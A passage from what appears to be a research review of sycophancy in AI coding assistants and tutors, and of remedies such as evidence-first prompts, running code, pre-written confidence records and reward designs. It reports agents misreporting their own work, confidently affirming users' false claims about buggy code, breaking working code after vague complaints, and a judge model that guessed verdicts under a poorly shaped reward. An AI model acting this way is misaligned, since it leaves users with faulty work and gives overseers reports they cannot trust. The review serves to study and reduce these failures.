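The accuracy figures come from a separate test without human participants, in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer to a factual question. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Without this pressure, all four versions scored about the same on a general knowledge test.

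People who discussed opinions with the accuracy-first version rated their satisfaction with it 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. They also trusted it less than the baseline and found it less respectful than any other version. The sycophantic versions did not get significantly better ratings than the baseline.

These results do not show that users prefer wrong help. The ratings of satisfaction, trust and respect come only from discussions of opinions, which had no correct answer, and nobody rated the replies from the factual test. In the email experiment, the quality of the final drafts did not differ significantly between versions. The accuracy-first version was also told to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, so people may have disliked its tone more than its disagreement.

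Training on ratings like these would favour the baseline over the accuracy-first version, but would do little to make a model more sycophantic than the baseline. In tests with two possible answers, the baseline already chose the one that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time.

The students' ratings in Bo and colleagues' study are more relevant to wrong help with code. The students did much worse with the affirming chatbot, but did not rate it significantly less helpful or reliable. People can also approve wrong code without being flattered, as the evaluators did in Wen and colleagues' training experiment.

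### Why records of objections miss accepted bugs

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. To identify failures, they used a language model to find places where the developer corrected the agent or objected to something it did. A second check left 16,118 episodes. In 17.8% of them, the agent had written faulty code, and in 22.6% it had misreported its own work, for example by saying that a feature worked when it didn't. An episode could fall into more than one category.

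This method can't find a bug that both the developer and the agent accepted. If the senior engineer asks for a docstring and is happy with the result, the session contains no objection, so the method records no failure. It would also miss the bug if the engineer found it a week later and fixed it without telling the agent. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses such cases, and add that it is more likely to miss small coding errors than problems developers usually complain about.

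Counting objections could make a worse assistant look better. In a hypothetical case, users vouch for 100 buggy functions. One assistant warns about 80 of the bugs, and 20 users reply that their code is fine. Another assistant warns about none, and nobody objects. The first assistant could then have 20 recorded failures and the second none. An agent that repairs the median function when the user asked only for a docstring could also draw a complaint about going beyond the request, a type of failure that Tang and colleagues found in 10.2% of episodes.

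The study also reports that only 9.3% of the episodes had a visible resolution, and that 91.5% of those resolutions required the developer to object first. The 91.5% figure is weak evidence of how often agents catch their own mistakes, because a mistake that the agent fixed before anyone objected would not normally count as an episode.

### Failures without an objection

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to count the failures that such methods miss. They used language models to look for failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, whether or not the user had objected. The models found a failure in 63% of conversations, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. In one common type, which the researchers call "the confidence trap", the assistant confidently gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it.

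Some of these users may have noticed the problem and left. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so any reaction to the answer went unrecorded. In the longer conversations, 50% of failures showed no sign of trouble. The researchers also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. These models failed much less often, but most of their failures still went unchallenged, which is almost inevitable because the user never replies to the new answer.

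*A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), by the same researchers, examines how often failures occur and how visible they are, depending on users' skill at working with AI. Among the least skilled users, 24% of conversations contained a failure, and 85.6% of those failures were invisible. Among the most skilled, 64% of conversations contained a failure, and 22.1% of those failures were invisible. By these figures, the least skilled users had more invisible failures, about 21 per 100 conversations compared with 14. Counting only visible failures would find about 3 per 100 conversations for the least skilled users and 50 for the most skilled.

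Part of that contrast follows from how the study measured skill. A language model rated users' skill from their conversations and counted passive acceptance as evidence of low skill. The skill it rated was skill with AI, which an experienced programmer may lack.

Neither study by Potts and Sudhof isolates cases where the assistant affirmed a user's false claim, and both cover all kinds of requests, not just programming. To measure accepted bugs, researchers would have to find messages in which users vouch for code and then check the code. If a session is linked to a public project, they could run tests on the code or look for later repairs, but they would still miss bugs that the tests didn't cover and nobody fixed.

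### Tutors and confident students

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tests GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tutors in six subjects, including computer science. A simulated student states a misconception with one of three levels of confidence, and the tutor replies. A programming student might say that `b = a` copies a list in Python, when both names actually refer to the same list. The student then presses the tutor to agree by citing an advanced special case, saying that their notes support the claim, or pleading not to be told they are wrong. The tutor fails if its second reply endorses the misconception or blurs the correction.

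Both tutors failed about 14% of the time overall. The table gives the failure rates for computer science alone, added up from the study's detailed results.

| How the student began | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe I'm wrong, but I think" | 8.8% | 18.3% |
| "I think" | 10.5% | 11.1% |
| "I'm pretty sure" | 11.9% | 16.7% |
| All | 10.4% | 15.3% |

Confidence had no consistent effect. The type of pressure mattered more. In computer science, pleading worked best, and the GPT-5.2 and Claude tutors each gave in 19.8% of the time. When the student cited notes, GPT-5.2 gave in 9.7% of the time and Claude 15.1%. A senior engineer's claim to have tested the code is more like citing notes than pleading, although a test is better evidence than notes.

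These rates depend heavily on who judged the replies. The same two models were the judges, and GPT-5.2 classified none of its own replies as failures. The researchers reviewed the 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and counted 520 as failures. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found that 10 were failures. If the other passed replies failed at the same rate, the overall failure rate would be about 23% instead of 14%.

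The study had no real students and didn't measure learning, so it can't show whether a tutor's agreement would have left anyone with a lasting misconception. The simulated students also only stated beliefs about programming. They didn't submit buggy code, which a tutor could have shown to be wrong by giving an input that makes it fail.

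## Tests of remedies, and what they cost

A remedy can also test an explanation of why an assistant accepts buggy code. Suppose an assistant accepts the buggy median function when the senior engineer vouches for it, but reports the bug if it has to run the function first. This suggests that it was able to find the bug but hadn't checked. If it runs the function, gets the wrong answer and still writes the docstring without a warning, the problem is that it doesn't report the bug. Few remedies distinguish between explanations this clearly, because most change several things at once. Many studies also test remedies only with users who are wrong, so the results don't show what happens when the user is right.

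### Evidence before the verdict

In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, Fahad, Asif and Tawhid tried a longer prompt on the two small models that had missed nearly every code smell when told that a tool had found no problems. The new prompt first quotes the user's statement and labels it "an unverified external claim", then defines the smell and shows the code. Before giving a verdict, the model must go through a checklist of signs, such as heavy dependence on another class. It must report no smell if it finds no signs and a major smell if it finds two or more clear ones, then explain its verdict by citing the evidence.

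With this prompt, the models found 35% to 63% of the real smells, depending on the model and the smell. For three of the four smells, 12.5% to 26.9% of verdicts still differed from those under the neutral prompt. For the fourth smell, classes that mostly hold data, the figures were 41.5% and 46.3%, which is above the 12–26% range given in the paper's summary.

Finding more smells did not always mean better judgment. Qwen found 35% of the real data classes, up from at most 4%, but only 18% of the classes it flagged were real. About a fifth of the samples had this smell, so random flags would have been right about as often. The researchers still counted its explanations as using purely technical vocabulary. Qwen did better on classes that do too much, where 46% of its flags were right. The results table omits the neutral prompt, so it doesn't show whether detection returned to normal.

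The test reveals little about why the models had accepted the code, because Fahad and colleagues did not test the parts of the new prompt separately. The misleading prompts told the models to answer "none", while the new one presents the user's message as a quotation, labels it unverified, and adds a checklist and a rule for the verdict. If the label alone had restored detection, the models had probably been deferring to the claim, whereas if the checklist alone had been enough, they had probably not been examining the code.

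### Reviewing the code without the claim

A simpler remedy is to delete the claim before the model reviews the code. Controlled experiments already show the effect, because their neutral prompts leave the claim out. In Moon and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted fewer wrong Java programs without the "correct code" comment, but it also rejected more correct ones. When a model reports a bug only after the claim is deleted, the claim prevented the report, but we can't tell from this whether the model had treated the claim as evidence or deferred to the user.

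Deleting everything the user says about the code would protect a model from wrong diagnoses, but it can also remove correct ones that help. All five models that Jaiswal and colleagues tested repaired the most programs when given a person's correct diagnosis of the bug, and fewer when they had to find the cause themselves.

A filter should also keep what the user says about the requirements and about facts the assistant can't check, such as what an internal service returns. For example, a reviewer who never saw "We want the higher of the two middle values" would report a bug that isn't there.

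One compromise is to have the model review the code before it reads the user's claim that the code is correct. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* describes Christian and Mazor's Self-Blinding, in which a fresh copy of the model evaluates a decision before seeing context that might bias it. To review code, that copy would still need the requirements, so someone or something would have to separate them from the claim.

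Removing a wrong claim may not help once the model has acted on it. Jaiswal and colleagues took programs that had been damaged by repeated wrong diagnoses and gave the models up to five rounds to repair them with no outside diagnosis. The models failed to repair most of them. However, the models had already handled these programs badly, so some may have been hard to repair anyway.

### Running the code

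Moon and colleagues found that writing tests before judging the code weakened the comment's effect but didn't eliminate it. Running the code is a stronger check, because the output doesn't depend on who vouched for the program. If the median function is supposed to return the usual median, its output for [1, 2, 3, 4] shows that the code is wrong. If the assistant includes this input in its reply, the engineer can settle the dispute in a few seconds.

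Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, built a code judge called Arbiter around this idea. It receives a programming contest problem and one attempted solution, but never sees the official tests or a correct solution. It can write and run its own tests. To reject a program, it must normally submit a diagnosis and an input that should make the program fail. A separate system checks that the problem allows this input and that the program fails on it. The experiment tests how well Arbiter checks code, but not whether it would resist a user's claim that the code is correct, because no user makes that claim.

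The table shows results for one underlying model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, at three stages. The first row covers wrong programs from two benchmarks, and the second covers 900 programs from one of those benchmarks.

| | Without tools | With tools | With tools, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs broken by a valid input | 16.1% | 40.6% | 62.7% |
| Correct verdicts | 65.1% | 71.4% | 87.4% |

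Two thirds of the 900 programs were wrong, so rejecting every program would have been correct about 67% of the time. Tools alone more than doubled the share of programs the model could break, which suggests that much of the difficulty had been in reading the code. Training then taught the model to use the tools better.

Deng and colleagues had to reward the model for providing evidence. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, the model could do well by guessing, because 85% of the training programs were wrong. Its tool use fell from 4.9 calls per program to fewer than one, and its accuracy on separate programs stayed at 56–58%. In the final version, a correct rejection alone received a reward of 0.05, and an input that broke the program added 0.75.

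They also tried an extra penalty for accepting wrong programs. On the harder contest problems, the false acceptance rate fell from 11% to 7%, but the false rejection rate rose from 23% to 37%. By these figures, d' went from about 2.0 to 1.8. The penalty made the judge more willing to reject programs but no better at telling which ones were wrong. They left it out of the final version.

### Disputes that a test can't settle

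A remedy can only be tested on code whose correct behavior is known. Contest problems specify that behavior exactly, but a request for a docstring may not. If an assistant doesn't know what the engineer wants the function to return for even-length lists, it should report what the function currently returns and ask whether that is intended.

Tests can also miss a bug. One of Deng and colleagues' benchmarks contains 1,046 programs that had passed their original tests before somebody found an input that broke them. Arbiter rejected 83% of these but found a working counterexample for only 51%, so it correctly rejected about a third of the programs without being able to prove them wrong. If an assistant searches for a failing input and finds none, that is some evidence that the code is correct, but not proof.

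Some code can't run in the assistant's environment, perhaps because it depends on a company's internal service. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied similar disputes in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, except that their users wrongly blame correct work. In each of 365 tasks, an agent has correct work and some evidence supporting it, but can't get the facts that would refute the accusation. In one task, a manager blames an approved security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6-Sol recognised that removing the certificate's entry would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway.

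The researchers then gave two models a rule to demand new, independently checkable evidence before undoing verified work. The share of runs in which the agent damaged the work fell from 41.9% to 13.2%. But every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would have had a perfect score. The rule's effect when the user is right has not been measured.

### Users who wrongly attack working code

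Bui tested both kinds of complaint in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*. As in Mao and colleagues' study, the mistaken user complains about working code instead of calling buggy code correct. The model should disagree in both situations, but here a model that gives in makes an unnecessary change rather than failing to warn about a bug.

In this method, an agent writes a private record before it reads the user's next message. The record lists claims about the work, the agent's confidence in each one, and the basis for that confidence, such as a passing test or only a guess. If the user objects vaguely to something the agent was confident about, the agent keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the objection is specific, the agent checks that case. If the user identifies a fault in a part the agent was unsure about, the agent fixes it.

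In one session, the agent had written code for handling cookies that passed all 153 tests. The simulated user said it didn't "seem right" and told the agent to redo it. Without a record that the code had passed, the agent apologised, rewrote the code and broke three tests. With that record, it left the code alone and asked what needed changing.

The table shows how often agents edited code after mistaken complaints, and how many tasks they completed, first without the record and then with it. Most models had only 20 tasks.

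| Gemini model | Unnecessary edits | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 53.6% → 59.1% | 45% → 20% |
| 3.5 Flash | 56.0% → 25.0% | 20% → 15% |
| 3.6 Flash | 75.0% → 45.5% | 45% → 25% |
| 3.8 Flash | 80.0% → 50.0% | 55% → 70% |
| 4.0 Argon | 57.9% → 22.9% | 30% → 35% |

In the main results, the rate for the last four models fell from 56–80% to 23–50%. The weakest model, which appears only in an appendix, made slightly more unnecessary edits. Three of the five models also completed fewer tasks. Bui suggests that a record written before the agent has run any tests can commit it to an unfinished draft.

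The best evidence about the cause comes from comparing records written before and after the models read the criticism. In a test that did not involve coding, five models each received mistaken criticism of 15 correct reports or calculations and valid criticism of five flawed ones. Without a record, the models spoiled 54.7% of the correct pieces. Writing the record after reading the criticism reduced this only to 45.3%, while writing it beforehand reduced it to 12.0%, and the models still fixed 23 of the 25 flawed pieces, compared with 24 without a record. The instructions were the same in both versions with a record, so the criticism seems to have affected how the models assessed their own work, as well as what they told the user.

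Simply telling a model to stand firm made it less likely to act on valid bug reports. In another test, Gemini 3.5 Flash received mostly valid bug reports while it was still writing code. When told to hold its position unless the user gave new evidence, it left the code unchanged after 6 of 11 valid reports. When told to review its own work first, it left the code unchanged after 7 of 10. The ordinary agent and the agent with the record both edited the code after every valid report, and they completed the same number of tasks.

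The record had a similar drawback once the code was finished. In a further test, the agent submitted a patch and then received a complaint about one requirement. Hidden tests showed whether the complaint was valid or mistaken. The first column below is the share of mistaken complaints that led the agent to break a requirement it had met. The second is the share of valid complaints after which it changed nothing.

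| Gemini model | Broke working code | Ignored a valid complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21.2% → 9.1% | 55.3% → 71.1% |
| 3.5 Flash | 17.0% → 9.4% | 0.0% → 11.8% |
| 3.6 Flash | 9.1% → 4.3% | 0.0% → 21.4% |
| 3.8 Flash | 16.7% → 0.0% | 16.7% → 38.5% |

Each figure in the second column is based on only 12 to 38 complaints, but all four models moved in the same direction. A firmer model accepts fewer mistaken complaints but rejects more valid ones, unless it also gets better at telling them apart. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that this trade-off depends partly on the length of the reply. When models had no room to finish reasoning, suppressing sycophancy also suppressed self-correction. When they could reason at length, sycophancy could be suppressed without suppressing self-correction.

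A record can also preserve a mistake. In one session, the agent correctly ignored a vague complaint, but then cited it in its next record as evidence that the work needed revision. After another complaint, the agent rewrote the code, which then no longer met five of the six goals it had met before.

The senior engineer's message is a further problem for this method because the claim comes with the code, so the assistant has no earlier checks to record. It would have to review the function before reading what the engineer says about it.

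### Changing the training

Training could make these precautions less necessary, but the best-known proposals have no results on code. Wei and colleagues trained Flan-PaLM on made-up examples in which the user's opinion was unrelated to the truth. In one, a professor disagrees that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, but the right answer is still that it does. They removed statements that the model judged wrongly when the prompt contained no opinion, because it could not have learned from them that the truth was separate from the user's opinion.

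After this training, all but the smallest model rejected false sums almost every time, even when the user endorsed them. The examples contained no mathematics, so the training had changed how the models used the user's opinion rather than taught them to add. The smallest model always agreed with the false sums. For code, teaching a model to disregard the user's opinion would go slightly too far, because a programmer's claim that code is correct is some evidence that it is.

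In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers record a model's answer to a plain question, then train it to give the same answer when the user says they prefer a wrong option. They tested this on multiple-choice questions. Applied to code, the method would train the model to give the review it wrote under a neutral prompt even when the user says the code is correct. The model would still miss any bug it missed under the neutral prompt.

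Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose a limit on preference training, so that it can't make a model agree with false claims more often than the starting model did. They subtract a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false claim. The smallest sufficient penalty is

λ = max(0, β × log(m₁ / m₀))

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing replies and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. In the earlier example, where accepting the bug earned 0.5 more than warning about it, the penalty is 0.5 and acceptance stays at 30%.

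The rate of deference does not go below 30%, so the limit prevents new deference without removing existing deference. Yao and colleagues found some deference to claims in every base model they tested. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia warn that neutral replies are hard to distinguish from mild endorsements. A docstring with no warning is one such case. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty mathematically but did not train a model with it.

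Arbiter and *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) both tested rewards for counterexamples on code. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two small models to judge Python functions, half of which had a planted bug. Nobody told the models that the code was correct. A model that answered "correct" always received a reward b, even if the function was buggy, to imitate a bug that the tests miss. A model that answered "buggy" had to give an input, and received r if that input exposed a bug.

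If a model's counterexamples for buggy programs work with probability p, and each working one earns a reward of r, reporting a bug earns p × r on average. Reporting should therefore earn more than answering "correct" when p × r is greater than b, the reward for "correct". One model started with p = 0.735, so if b was 1, r had to be more than about 1.36. No run above this threshold ended with the model missing nearly all the bugs. For both code models, the researchers also found a lower reward at which every run ended that way. In runs just above the threshold, bug reports on code fell almost to zero before recovering.

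Too large a reward made the models reject more correct programs. When p × r was twice b, both models still recognised correct programs about as often as before training. When it was three times b, they recognised only 45% and 52% of them.
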